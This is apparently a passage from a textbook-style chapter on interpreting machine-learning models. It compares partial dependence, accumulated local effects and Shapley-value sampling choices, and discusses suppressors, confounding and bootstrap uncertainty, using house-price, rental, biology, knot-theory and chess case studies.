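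Economists usually summarise a linear regression by its coefficients, which give the effect of raising one feature by one unit while the others stay the same. In *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Marginal Effects and Shapley Values*, Cook, Modig and Palmer (2024) prove that for a linear model the slope of the partial dependence plot equals the coefficient. The slope can therefore serve as a coefficient for models that have none, though it may vary along the curve.

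### Homes that do not exist

Like LIME, partial dependence can use a model's predicted prices for homes unlike any in the training data. *Local-dependence and Accumulated Local Profiles* gives the example of a 20-square-metre apartment with five rooms. Partial dependence still includes the predictions for such homes in its average.

Floor area and distance from the centre cause the same problem, because homes near the centre tend to be small. Imagine a city where homes in the centre have 40 to 60 square metres, homes 5 kilometres out have 60 to 80, and homes 10 kilometres out have 80 to 100. There are equally many in each place, with evenly spread sizes. Each square metre adds 3 to the price and each kilometre subtracts 12. A model has learned this correctly for the homes that exist. For other sizes, it repeats the price of the nearest size it has seen at that distance, as models built from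 decision trees often do. The asterisks mark homes that do not exist:

| Distance | 40 m² | 60 m² | 80 m² | 100 m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 370 | 430 | 430* | 430* |
| 5 km | 370* | 370 | 430 | 430* |
| 10 km | 370* | 370* | 370 | 430 |
| Partial dependence | 370 | 390 | 410 | 430 |

The partial dependence plot rises by 20 for every 20 square metres, which suggests that a square metre is worth 1, but in every home that exists a square metre is worth 3. The plot correctly averages the model's predictions, but half of those predictions are for homes that do not exist.

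Averaging only the predictions for homes that have about the area in question might avoid this, but it would hide the effect of floor area here. Homes of around 50, 70 and 90 square metres all have an average predicted price of 400, because the larger homes are also farther from the centre and the two effects cancel out.

### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects, or ALE, deal with both problems by using only realistic homes and by averaging differences between predictions. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced the method. It divides the range of floor areas into intervals. For each home in an interval, it computes the predicted price at the upper end and at the lower end, with everything else unchanged, and subtracts one from the other. It averages these differences within each interval and then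 adds up the averages from left to right:

ALE(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, other features of home i) − f(zₖ₋₁, other features of home i)] − constant

The inner sum covers the nₖ homes in interval k, which runs from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ. The outer sum covers all intervals up to the one that contains x. The constant shifts the curve so that its average over the data is zero.

In the invented city, the interval from 40 to 60 square metres contains only homes in the centre, and their predictions rise from 370 to 430. The next interval contains only homes at 5 kilometres and the last only homes at 10 kilometres, and predictions rise by 60 in each. Before centring, the curve therefore rises from 0 to 60, 120 and then 180, a slope of 3 per square metre. Distance does not distort the result because each home keeps its own distance in both predictions.

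Apley tested ALE on simulated data with two features that were nearly equal for every data point. The true relationship was the first feature plus the square of the second. The partial dependence plots for a decision tree were far off, mainly because the tree's predictions were badly wrong where it had no data, while the ALE plots came close to the true effects. Apley then trained 50 neural networks on newly generated data. ALE was close to the truth every time, but partial dependence was often too inaccurate to be useful. ALE is also faster because it needs fewer predictions, 2,000 rather than 50,000 for 1,000 homes and 50 points on the curve.

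Each part of an ALE curve describes different homes, so *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) Plot*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook, warns against following a single home along it. The curve in the example rises by 180, but the model would add only 60 to the price of a 40-square-metre home in the centre if it grew to 100 square metres. The user also has to choose the number of intervals. Too many make the curve shaky, and too few hide its details. Features without a natural order, such as the neighbourhood, need an artificial one before their effects can be accumulated.

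The chapter recommends ALE in most situations because features are usually correlated to some extent. When features are uncorrelated, the chapter slightly favours partial dependence, which is easier to understand and can show a line for each home. No plot can help much when two features almost always change together. If every large home were far from the centre, asking what size alone does to the price would make little sense.

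### Aggregated Shapley values

Shapley values explain single predictions, but one can combine them into a global measure by averaging their absolute values over many homes:

importance of feature j = (1/n) × Σ |φⱼ for home i|

The four apartments in the permutation example have an average area of 60 square metres. Relative to that average, their areas contribute −60, −30, +30 and +60 to the predicted prices. These contributions average zero, but their absolute values average 45, so floor area moves a predicted price up or down by 45 on average.

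This differs from permutation importance, which compares predictions with actual prices. Suppose a model has memorised meaningless patterns in the ID numbers of its training listings. On new listings, the ID numbers may have large Shapley values because they change the predictions, but their permutation importance would be about zero or negative because they do not make the predictions more accurate. A researcher who wants to learn about the market should therefore be suspicious of a feature with large Shapley values and little permutation importance.

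Taking absolute values removes the direction of a feature's effect. Cook and colleagues keep the direction by plotting the average Shapley value at each value of a feature, such as building age. The result looks like a partial dependence plot, but it shows how far knowing the building's age moves the prediction from the average.

### What models learned about houses in Iowa and Idaho

Cook and colleagues, of the US Federal Reserve System, tested whether machine-learning models would find effects that a hedonic regression misses. A hedonic regression estimates a home's price from its characteristics, usually with one coefficient for each. Using data on almost 3,000 home sales in Ames, Iowa, between 2006 and 2010, they compared a linear regression with a random forest, gradient-boosted trees, a neural network and a support vector machine, which fits smooth curves. All the models predicted the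 logarithm of the price, so the effects are approximately percentage changes in price.

| Feature | Linear regression | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area, per extra 100 square feet | +2.35% at every size | Rises to +2.5% at 2,000 square feet, then falls to about zero above 5,000 |
| Age, per extra year | −0.24% at every age | −0.4% up to 25 years, about zero at 80 years, and +0.1% to +0.2% after 110 |
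| Lot area, per extra 1,000 square feet | +0.4% at every size | Rises up to 5,000 square feet, then falls to about zero near 15,000 |

The regression's coefficients show none of these changes. The pattern for lot area makes sense, since extra land may be worth most on small plots near the centre. The neural network showed similar patterns for age and lot area. Cook and colleagues checked which parts of the curves were reliable by retraining the models on many random resamples of the data and plotting the range of results. For lots above 15,000 square feet, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

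Predictive accuracy gives much less reason to prefer the curves. On held-out sales, the linear regression explained 83.7% of the variation in log prices. The boosted trees, the best of the other models, explained 84.2%, and the neural network explained 80.8%. If the curves described the market much better than straight lines do, the gain in accuracy would probably be larger.

Some of the flattening may also come from the method. Few houses in Ames have 5,000 square feet, but partial dependence assigns that size to every house, including those with one bathroom. The effect at that end of the curve could fall to zero because buyers don't value the extra space, or because the model has too few examples, as in the invented city. Cook and colleagues note that several effects diminish at values far from the average, which fits either explanation. The curves for floor area also differed considerably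 between models, which Cook and colleagues suggest can be a sign of too little data.

The non-linear effect of age was not new either. Cook and colleagues describe it as well known and cite a 1995 paper by Goodman and Thibodeau. The models learned its shape without anyone specifying it in advance, which is a good test of the method because the answer was already known. An economist who suspected a non-linear effect could also have added a term for it to the regression by hand.

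A comparison of home sales around Boise, Idaho, in 2019 and 2021 was closer to discovery. Many people had moved there from expensive cities during the pandemic, and Cook and colleagues trained separate models for each year to see how buyers' preferences had changed. Here the more flexible models predicted better. In 2019, the typical error was $72,500 for the linear regression and $59,600 for the boosted trees. In 2021, the errors were $115,000 and $103,000.

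In 2021, additional land raised the predicted price of homes on lots smaller than a quarter of an acre, while in 2019 it had no effect or a negative one. The premium for newer homes was also smaller in 2021. The boosted trees priced a house built in 2019 about 20% higher than a similar one built in 2010 if it sold in 2019, but no higher if it sold in 2021. The neural network also showed a smaller premium, but for homes built since about 1980. Cook and colleagues suggest that more buyers in 2021 may have planned to renovate. This hypothesis is reasonable and could be checked against building permits, but they do not test it.

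### Rents in seven German cities

In *Interpretable Machine Learning for the German residential rental market*, Bachmann (2025) used much more data, combining over 2.4 million apartment listings from 2009 to 2021 in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich, Cologne, Frankfurt, Stuttgart and Düsseldorf with statistics about each square kilometre. His models used 150 features to predict the asking rent per square metre, which averaged 11.35 euros. The tree-based program XGBoost was clearly the most accurate.

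Computing Shapley values for all the listings would have taken too long, so Bachmann used a sample of 2,946. For XGBoost, he compared the results with those from a random sample of 100,000. The average absolute contribution of a feature differed by at most 0.02 euros, so the small sample was large enough for this purpose. The table gives average absolute contributions in euros per square metre:

| | Linear regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
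|---|---|---|---|
| Typical prediction error | 2.9 | 2.75 | 2.12 |
| Largest contribution | Share of households with a German head (4.73) | Share of "non-European Islamic" residents (1.18) | Share of "non-European Islamic" residents (1.01) |
| Second largest | Number of residential buildings (1.47) | Munich (1.12) | Munich (0.78) |
| Sum over all features | 36.01 | 6.94 | 11.06 |
| Features with a contribution of zero | 22 | 104 | 25 |

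The regression's contributions add up to more than three times the average rent, so most of them must cancel out within each prediction. Bachmann takes this as a sign that the regression overshoots. The figure of 4.73 euros is not a believable estimate of what tenants pay for any feature. The contributions may be so large because the population statistics overlap, since a neighbourhood with more German households has fewer of other origins. A regression can give such features large opposite coefficients with little effect on the predicted rent.

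XGBoost's results were more plausible. Living space, the year of construction and a fitted kitchen were among its ten most influential features, and eight of the ten were also in the decision tree's top ten. Yes/no features accounted for 37% of total contributions, compared with 27% in the regression. Bachmann attributes this to the way trees combine features. In a tree model, for example, a fitted kitchen could add more to the rent in one city than in another, whereas a simple regression gives it the same value everywhere.

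These results describe the models more than the rental market. An average absolute contribution shows that living space affects the predictions, but not whether small apartments cost more per square metre than large ones. Bachmann suggests that the findings could guide policies such as rent regulation, but a government would need to know the direction and cause of each effect, and the study does not establish either.

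Oddly, apartments in the data with "simple" equipment had the highest average rent of any equipment category, 16.31 euros per square metre. Bachmann suggests that features describing an apartment's condition may explain little or that other factors are involved. A labelling error seems more likely, because his table contains another category called "simple", with the lowest average, 8.89 euros. If luxury apartments were mislabelled as "simple", a model trained on the data would learn that simple equipment raises the rent, and an explanation of the model would make this error look like a fact about the market.

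### Experiments on DNA and antibiotics

Biologists and chemists can often run experiments, which house-price researchers can rarely do. In 2021, Avsec and colleagues published BPNet, a neural network that predicts where certain proteins attach to the DNA of mouse stem cells. These proteins help switch genes on and off. Each recognises a short pattern of DNA letters, called a motif, but does not attach everywhere its motif occurs. The researchers wanted to know what else affects where the proteins attach.

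The researchers used DeepLIFT, a method similar to layer-wise relevance propagation, to give every letter in a DNA sequence a contribution to the predicted binding. Another program collected the stretches with high contributions and grouped similar ones into motifs. They then placed pairs of motifs in random DNA sequences and varied the distance between them, much as partial dependence varies one feature. The predictions suggested that a protein called Nanog binds more readily to motifs spaced at multiples of about 10.5 letters, the length of one turn of the DNA helix. They also suggested that a nearby motif for another protein, Sox2, helps Nanog attach, but that a Nanog motif does little to help Sox2 attach.

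To test the one-sided relationship, the team edited the DNA of living cells. Destroying a Sox2 motif reduced Nanog binding nearby, while destroying a Nanog motif had little effect on Sox2 binding. This is strong evidence because the cells' response doesn't depend on the network's predictions. But the edits covered only a tiny fraction of these proteins' binding sites, so they don't show that the relationship holds everywhere.

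Wong and colleagues (2023) used explanations to look for new antibiotics. They tested whether 39,312 chemical compounds stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections, and whether they harmed human cells. They trained neural networks on the results and used the networks to screen about 12 million other compounds. For each promising compound, a search algorithm removed parts of the molecule to find a small piece that was enough to keep the predicted activity high. Molecules that share such a piece may form a new class of antibiotics.

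The researchers tested 283 compounds in the laboratory, and active compounds were more common in the classes identified from the explanations. One class worked against bacteria that resist existing drugs and reduced infections in mice. The networks could have proposed individual compounds without explanations, but the explanations added a guess about which part of a molecule made it work, so that chemists could look for related compounds. The laboratory results support that guess for one class, although many of the compounds tested were inactive.

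### A conjecture about knots that was false at first

Mathematicians can confirm a pattern by proving it. They describe a knot, which is a closed loop in space, with quantities that stay the same when the loop is moved without being cut. Some of these quantities are geometric, such as the volume of the space around the knot. Another, the signature, is a whole number from a different branch of mathematics. In 2021, Davies and colleagues from DeepMind and several universities asked whether a knot's geometry is related to its signature.

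Researchers trained a neural network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric quantities. It was right for about 78% of knots, which suggested that the two were related. They then averaged the size of the gradient for each input over many knots, and three inputs stood out. A network trained on only those three did about as well as the original, which confirmed that the attribution had identified the relevant inputs.

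The mathematicians in the group combined the three numbers into a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured that it is close to twice the signature:

|2 × signature − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are numbers that stay the same for every knot. The conjecture held in several large collections of knots, but the researchers constructed others that violated it. They then proved a corrected version in which the permitted difference also depends on how narrow the space around the knot becomes.

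More testing on similar knots would not have revealed the error, because the knots that violate the first version were too unusual to appear in the collections. The mathematicians used attribution to decide where to look, but the counterexamples and the proof did not depend on it, so the theorem would remain true even if the network had been poor or the gradients misleading.

### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

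A model may also have useful knowledge that is hard to state as a formula or a rule. Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for such knowledge in AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself and is stronger than any human. A chess idea usually involves a plan over several moves, whereas feature attributions would show which squares mattered for a single move. The researchers looked instead for directions in the network's internal numbers that distinguished the sequences of moves AlphaZero preferred from inferior ones. They discarded ideas already found in human games and, of the rest, kept those that another network could learn from examples.

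Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions based on these ideas. They studied AlphaZero's moves in some of the positions, then tried new positions that used the same ideas, and all four did better. The test is appealing because it measures whether people have learned the ideas. But four players is a very small sample, and there was no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with unusual positions.

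### How many hypotheses survive?

As with fault-finding, published successes don't show how often explanations mislead researchers. A 2023 study by Delavari and colleagues is unusually helpful because it reports every hypothesis and its outcome. Neural networks can tell from a photograph of the retina whether a person is male or female, which eye doctors cannot normally do. The researchers trained such a network, studied its heatmaps and listed 14 hypotheses about how male and female eyes differ.

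They tested all 14 hypotheses on photographs from an independent dataset, and nine showed a significant difference. Only five of those nine replicated on a further dataset. For example, male eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches, and a darker area around the optic nerve. Some of the other hypotheses may describe real differences that were too small to detect, but a researcher who had published from the heatmaps alone would have announced all 14, nine of them without good support.

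Learning about the five confirmed differences helped 26 eye doctors tell male from female retinas. They did no better than chance before the training and much better after it.

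## When an explanation of the model is also true of the world

The network could tell male from female retinas, yet only five of the 14 hypotheses that researchers drew from its heatmaps held up. An inference from a model to the world can fail at several points. Suppose someone explains a price model and concludes that an extra square metre is worth 3,000 euros in a certain city. The conclusion depends on four conditions:

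1. The explanation is faithful, so the model really does add 3,000 euros per square metre.
2. The model fits the data-generating process, the real-world process that produced the sale prices.
3. The quantity that the method computes answers the question. How prices differ between small and large homes is one question, and how much an extension would add is another.
4. The estimate is precise enough that a new sample of sales would give a similar figure.

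An auditor needs only the first condition, but someone who wants to learn about the market needs all four. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe this as a difference in attitude. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or rules, whereas a scientist trusts it enough to learn from it. Freiesleben and colleagues advise scientists to audit a model first and draw conclusions from it only after several rounds of checking and improvement.

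### From a question to an estimate

Freiesleben and colleagues start with a question about the world and ask whether a perfect model could answer it. By "perfect" they mean a model with the lowest possible expected error for the given features. If even that model could not answer the question, there is no point in explaining a real one.

A perfect model's predictions depend on how its developers measure error. It predicts the average price of homes with the same features if they use squared error, and the median if they use absolute error. A few luxury sales can raise the average a lot and hardly change the median, so two perfect models of the same market can predict different prices. A perfect model can also have large errors if the recorded features contain little information about the price.

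The paper illustrates the approach with a fictional researcher who wants to know how language skills relate to maths skills. She has real data on students in Portuguese schools, with 32 attributes for each student and grades from 0 to 20. She can answer her question directly with a linear regression that has the Portuguese grade as its only feature. The coefficient of 0.77 means that students with one more point in Portuguese score 0.77 points higher in maths on average.

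A neural network that uses all the attributes is more accurate, and lowers the average squared error on held-out students from 16.0 to 8.9. But none of its weights corresponds to the relationship between the two grades, so she has to extract it from the predictions:

1. She states the question exactly: what is the expected maths grade of a student with a given Portuguese grade?
2. She checks that a perfect model could answer it. It could, if she also knew how the other attributes vary among students with that grade.
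3. She chooses a matching method, which is to average the network's predictions over students who have that grade.
4. She estimates the average from her data. Some grades are rare, so she adds copies of the students with their Portuguese grades shifted by up to three points, on the grounds that grades are somewhat noisy anyway.
5. She calculates how uncertain the result is.

The resulting curve is reliable for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17. Few students have grades outside that range, so the true average there could be far from the curve. Unlike ordinary partial dependence, the method in the third step largely avoids unlikely combinations of attributes.

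Even a perfect answer would describe only how the two grades are associated. Whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve a student's maths is a causal question, and we cannot normally answer it with a model trained to predict grades.

### Two features with the same information

Step three is harder when features are strongly correlated. Suppose every home in a city has exactly one room for every 20 square metres. A model values each home at 100 + 3 × area, in thousands of euros, and ignores the number of rooms. The average home has 80 square metres and four rooms, and the model values it at 340. A home with 60 square metres and three rooms is valued at 280, which is 60 less.

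To compute Shapley values, one needs a prediction for a home whose number of rooms is known but whose area is not. There are two ways to fill in the area:

- Independent sampling draws the area from all homes in the city, whatever their number of rooms. The average prediction is then 340, the same as with nothing known.
- Joint sampling draws it only from homes with three rooms. They all have 60 square metres, so the prediction is 280.

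With independent sampling, the area gets −60 and the rooms get 0. With joint sampling, whichever feature comes first accounts for the whole −60 and the other adds nothing, so each gets −30 on average over the two orders. Researchers also call independent sampling "interventional" or "marginal", and joint sampling "conditional" or "observational".

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a similar example to argue for independent sampling. They distinguish a real feature of an object from the number entered into the program. In the real city, three rooms always come with 60 square metres. But anyone can type a different number of rooms into the program, and this model's output will not change. An explanation of the program should therefore give the number of rooms zero relevance. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with joint sampling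 and used independent sampling as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with independent sampling.

Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite position for risk management, according to Sarpong and Commey. They objected that independent sampling tests the model on inputs that never occur, and that this can produce implausibly large attributions for correlated features. Three formulas that agree on every home in the city show what they mean:

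| Model | Area, independent | Rooms, independent | Area, joint | Rooms, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 + 3 × area | −60 | 0 | −30 | −30 |
| 100 + 60 × rooms | 0 | −60 | −30 | −30 |
| 100 + 9 × area − 120 × rooms | −180 | +120 | −30 | −30 |

The attributions of −180 and +120 are correct for the third formula, but they do not describe the housing market. Joint sampling gives the same attributions for all three formulas because it only uses predictions for homes that exist, and the formulas agree on those homes.

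### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the purpose, and illustrate this with two experiments.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a logistic regression on data from the lending website LendingClub to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then changed up to ten of them, one after another, to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from independent sampling than when it came from joint sampling. This was bound to happen, because in a logistic regression the independent Shapley value of a feature is exactly the change in the model's risk score (the log odds of default) from setting that feature to its average. The experiment is still a fair illustration, because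 an applicant who wants a different decision needs to know which inputs the bank's model uses, and joint sampling also gives credit to inputs that the model ignores.

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to discover which genes affect the response to a drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, chose 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of those 40 and then adding some noise. They then trained a Lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. At each position in the ranking, joint sampling recovered more of the 40 genes than independent sampling did, because it gave some of the credit to genes that the Lasso had left out.

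Chen and colleagues got about equally good results by replacing the Lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features, and going back to independent sampling. Training the elastic net took seconds, while the calculations for joint sampling took six hours on a laptop. A researcher can therefore sometimes deal with correlation by changing the model instead of the explanation.

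Independent sampling is usually better for finding faults. If a clerk enters the wrong number of rooms, the first formula in the table is unaffected but the second is wrong by 60 for each room miscounted, and only independent sampling shows this difference. Joint sampling helps an auditor mainly to find proxies. It is safer for extracting knowledge, because the three formulas fit this city's data equally well and a conclusion about the market should not depend on which one the training program happened to find.

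However, joint sampling does not show that area and rooms are equally responsible for prices. Each gets −30 because of the rule for dividing shared credit. Estimating how the price would change if a wall were added to make another room would require sales of homes with the same area but different numbers of rooms, and this city has none. *Shapley Values* suggests treating correlated features as a single feature. The pair then gets −60, which is less detailed but avoids dividing credit between features whose effects the data cannot separate.

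### A feature that corrects another feature

A faithful explanation of a very accurate model can also highlight a feature that has nothing to do with the outcome. Suppose an assessor visits each home and gives it a condition score. The score equals the home's true quality plus the assessor's mood that day, and a second column in the data records the mood. The price depends only on quality:

price = 200 + 10 × quality

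The data do not include quality, but a model can recover it by subtracting the mood from the score:

prediction = 200 + 10 × score − 10 × mood

| | Quality | Mood | Score | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home to explain | 6 | +2 | 8 | 260 |
| Reference home | 5 | 0 | 5 | 250 |

The score contributes +30 and the mood −20, which add up to the difference of +10. Single removals, LIME, Shapley values with independent sampling and integrated gradients all give these same contributions, because the model is a simple sum. Yet homes that the assessor visited in a good mood sell for the same average price as the others. The mood is a suppressor, a feature that improves predictions only by removing irrelevant variation from another feature.

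*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) uses an equally simple formula to show how suppressors mislead people. The model here subtracts the assessor's mood so that its valuations do not depend on it. A researcher who saw the −20 might conclude that cheerful assessors lower prices. An auditor might object that a valuation should not depend on somebody's mood and delete the column. The model would then have only the score. If quality and mood vary equally, the best linear formula adds 5 for each point of the score and values the home at 265. An assessor whose mood is two points better now raises the estimate by 10, so the deletion has introduced the dependence on mood that the auditor wanted to remove.

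The same could happen with a feature such as sex or race. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model with a non-zero weight on such a feature may be exploiting it or using it to remove the feature's influence from other inputs. Their medical example is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model may need the patient's age to determine whether a reading is high.

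Readable models don't avoid the problem, since anyone can see the coefficient of −10 on mood and still misunderstand it. Tests that remove features don't expose the problem either. The model's errors grow when mood is removed, so a method that highlights mood scores well on these tests.

Joint sampling reduces the mood's contribution without eliminating it. Suppose quality and mood follow bell curves of equal width. Knowing only the mood leaves the expected price at 250. Knowing only the score raises it to 265, and adding the mood then lowers it to 260. The mood therefore contributes 0 when added first and −5 when added second, an average of −2.5.

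### Must an important feature be related to the outcome?

Haufe and colleagues want explanation methods to meet a formal standard called the statistical association property. If a method gives a feature non-zero importance, that feature must be statistically associated with the outcome. They list many methods that violate it, including the gradient, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, permutation importance and partial dependence. They consider the property necessary for finding faults and for scientific discovery.

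This seems too strict a standard for describing a model. The mood input changes the output, so an explanation that gave it zero importance would be wrong about the program. The property makes more sense for claims about the world, but even there it can exclude too much. Suppose half the homes have a gas boiler and, independently, half have a gas supply. Buyers pay extra if a home has both or neither. Knowing only whether a home has a boiler doesn't help predict its price, so an explanation with this property would have to give the boiler zero importance, even though the boiler and the gas supply together determine what buyers pay.

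Some of the newer methods that meet the standard under certain conditions relate each feature to the outcome separately. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, acknowledge that this misses features that matter only in combination. They also show why a method that considers features together needs more than data. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

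Carbohydrates are in grams, and diabetes is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for those who don't. A glucose reading of 129 is normal for a healthy patient who ate 110 grams, because 85 + 44 = 129. The same reading suggests diabetes in a patient who ate only 10 grams, because 85 + 4 + 40 = 129. At the same glucose level, diabetes is therefore less likely in patients who ate more, so large breakfasts get negative Shapley values. A reader could take this to mean that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

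Martin and Haufe change what it means for the other features to be known. Ordinary Shapley values with joint sampling measure what breakfast reveals about patients whose glucose happens to be 129. Their version measures what breakfast would reveal if someone had artificially set the glucose to 129. Neither breakfast nor diabetes would then have influenced the reading, so breakfast reveals nothing about diabetes and gets a value of zero.

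The correction works only if the user already knows that breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose, and if no hidden factor affects several of the variables. These effects on glucose are well known, but a researcher looking for new relationships often lacks such knowledge.

It is also unclear how much harm suppressors do in practice. Haufe and colleagues say that they are widespread in real data. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that various methods failed to dismiss suppressors in simulations, but says that the effect of suppressors on real explanations is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields. It recommends running simulations with realistic data from the relevant field. A quick check is to compare each highlighted feature with the outcome. If homes that assessors visited in good and bad moods sell for the same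 price on average, mood is either a suppressor or part of an interaction, and someone who knows how the assessors work can probably tell which.

### What would a renovation add?

Owners who look at an explanation often want to know what they could change. But a feature may stand in for something missing from the data, as the cat ban did for a building's age. For example, a model might add 30,000 euros to the predicted price of homes with a new kitchen, even though an owner who installs one would gain only 10,000.

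This could happen if owners with money to spend also replace the wiring, and the data do not include wiring. Suppose new wiring adds 40,000 euros to a home's price, and 70% of homes with a new kitchen have it, compared with 20% of the others. On average, homes with a new kitchen then sell for 10,000 more because of the kitchen and 0.5 × 40,000 = 20,000 more because of the wiring. The owner's budget is a confounder, a common cause of the new kitchen and of something else that raises the price.

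An attribution can also be smaller than a feature's real effect. New windows may raise a home's price mainly by improving its energy rating. If the rating is one of the model's features, the windows may receive no attribution, although an owner who installed them would gain from the better rating. Other features are consequences of what the model predicts. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a genetic condition that affects behaviour. Treating the behaviour would change a model's diagnosis but not the patient's genes.

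A causal reading is possible with further assumptions. Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, list the usual ones in order to estimate how inputs affect a model's output. Applied to the effect of a kitchen on actual prices, they are:

- Consistency: a home that already has a new kitchen sells for what it would sell for if someone had installed that kitchen as a planned change.
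- Positivity: every type of home in the data has some chance of having a new kitchen and some chance of not having one.
- No interference: one owner's kitchen does not affect the price of the neighbour's home, and all new kitchens are much the same.
- No unobserved confounders: the data include everything that influences both who gets a new kitchen and the price.

The last assumption is the hardest because observational data alone cannot test it. If wiring were in the data and no other confounder were missing, an accurate model could compare homes with the same wiring and find the correct 10,000. Freiesleben and colleagues note that partial dependence then equals a standard formula for estimating causal effects. The formula requires that the other features account for all confounding and include no consequences of the change, such as the energy rating in the windows example.

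*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) uses causal discovery algorithms, which look for patterns of correlation that only some causal structures can produce. The result for each feature may be that it causes the model's prediction, that the feature and the prediction only share a hidden cause, or that the data are not enough to tell. These results depend on assumptions, for example that two causal effects never cancel out exactly. Because the results concern the causes of a prediction, they would help an auditor more than an owner planning a renovation. The most convincing evidence for the owner would come from homes where something unrelated to budget or condition, such as a lottery for renovation grants, determined who got a new kitchen.

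### Equally accurate models with different explanations

The city where the number of rooms tracks floor area perfectly is an extreme case, but real datasets often allow many models with almost the same accuracy. One may rely on floor area, another on the number of rooms and a third on the number of bathrooms. A researcher who explains only one of these models may report the feature it relies on as a discovery, even though the selection of that feature was arbitrary.

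Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed model class reliance to deal with this. It is the range of their permutation ratio, which is 1 if a model does not rely on the feature, over all models of a certain type that are nearly as accurate as the best one. To calculate it, a researcher takes three steps:

1. Choose a class of models, such as all linear regressions with the available features.
2. Decide how much extra error is acceptable, for example 5% more than the best model's.
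3. Among the models within that limit, find the lowest and the highest reliance on the feature.

Suppose the range is 1 to 6 for floor area, 1 to 5 for rooms and 3 to 4 for location. Then some good models don't rely on area and others don't rely on rooms, but every good model relies on location. This is a much stronger finding than high importance in a single model, because it does not depend on which model the researcher trained.

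The range still depends on the chosen class and the accepted error. A neural network might predict well without location even if no linear regression can. Searching for the extremes is also much harder for neural networks than for linear models. A feature that all accurate models must use may still be a suppressor, like the assessor's mood in the condition score example.

A simpler precaution is to train several types of model and compare their explanations, as Cook and colleagues did with house prices. Agreement is reassuring, though all the models could have learned the same bias from the data. With chest X-rays from two hospitals, for example, quite different networks might all learn to recognise the hospital.

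### How precise is the answer?

An explanation is a number or a curve calculated from a limited sample of data, so it can be reported with a margin of error, like an average or a regression coefficient. Cook and colleagues calculated margins of error for their house-price explanations with the bootstrap, which involves retraining the model on random resamples of the data. Each resample has as many homes as the original dataset, but some homes appear more than once and others not at all, which imitates the effect of collecting new data.

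For a linear regression, the bootstrap gives roughly the same margins of error as the standard formulas, which is a good reason to trust it. Neural networks have no standard formula, but the bootstrap works the same way for them and only takes more computing time.

Retraining is essential for measuring model error, which arises because the trained model differs from a perfect one. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish this from estimation error, which comes from computing the explanation on a limited number of cases. Resampling those cases without retraining the model measures only estimation error. In the example of the students' grades, most of the uncertainty came from the model, so an interval that left it out would have been much too narrow. Similarly, when Shapley values come with a margin of error for random sampling alone, the margin measures only how well the program has approximated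 the values for one model. A second model trained on new data might have quite different values.

Retraining cannot reveal an error that every new model repeats. If prices level off for very large homes, a linear regression will miss this every time, and its narrow interval will surround the wrong slope. Freiesleben and colleagues must therefore assume that the training method is right on average, and they acknowledge that nobody can test this. Bootstrap intervals also do not account for confounding. In the kitchen example, more data would narrow the interval around 30,000 euros without moving it closer to 10,000.

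### Deciding what counts as correct

Many disputes about explanation methods persist because nobody has said what a correct explanation would be. Haufe and colleagues argue that developers tend to invent an algorithm first and then look for uses, so the algorithm itself becomes the definition of importance. In the 2026 version of their paper, they propose that developers first ask users what they need to know, then define the problem mathematically, design a method for it, and test the method on data with known answers.

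People with different questions about a model would probably need different kinds of explanation. A regulator may ask whether the model disadvantages one sex, a doctor may ask whether it relies on a hospital tag, and a developer may ask which inputs it could do without. Haufe and colleagues argue that no single explanation can answer all three questions. Even the term "Shapley value" is too vague, because Sarpong and Commey report that Sundararajan and Najmi counted four versions for explaining models.

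The proposal has limits, some of which Haufe and colleagues concede. A formal definition can be precise and still miss what users meant, and no proof can rule that out. Even a reasonable definition can easily leave out something important, as their own association property would leave out the gas boiler. Artificial test data can show that a method fails but cannot cover every real situation.

Freiesleben and colleagues say that scientists would ideally avoid black boxes and use only models in which each part stands for something in the world, as the coefficient of 0.77 did for the two grades, but that this is often impossible. If a process is too complicated for such a model, the model's parts will be easy to read but wrong about the world. They think a black box with a well-chosen explanation may then be the only option.

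Treating explanations as statistics is a more modest reform, and researchers can adopt it before they agree on definitions. For example, a study of house prices could report that, among homes of 40 to 100 square metres at the same distance from the centre, each extra square metre is associated with a price about 3,000 euros higher, instead of calling floor area "the most important feature". It could add a 95% interval of 2,600 to 3,400 euros that accounts for variation from retraining the model. Another team could check that result against new sales, and an owner planning an extension could see that adding a square metre would not necessarily raise the price by 3,000 euros.
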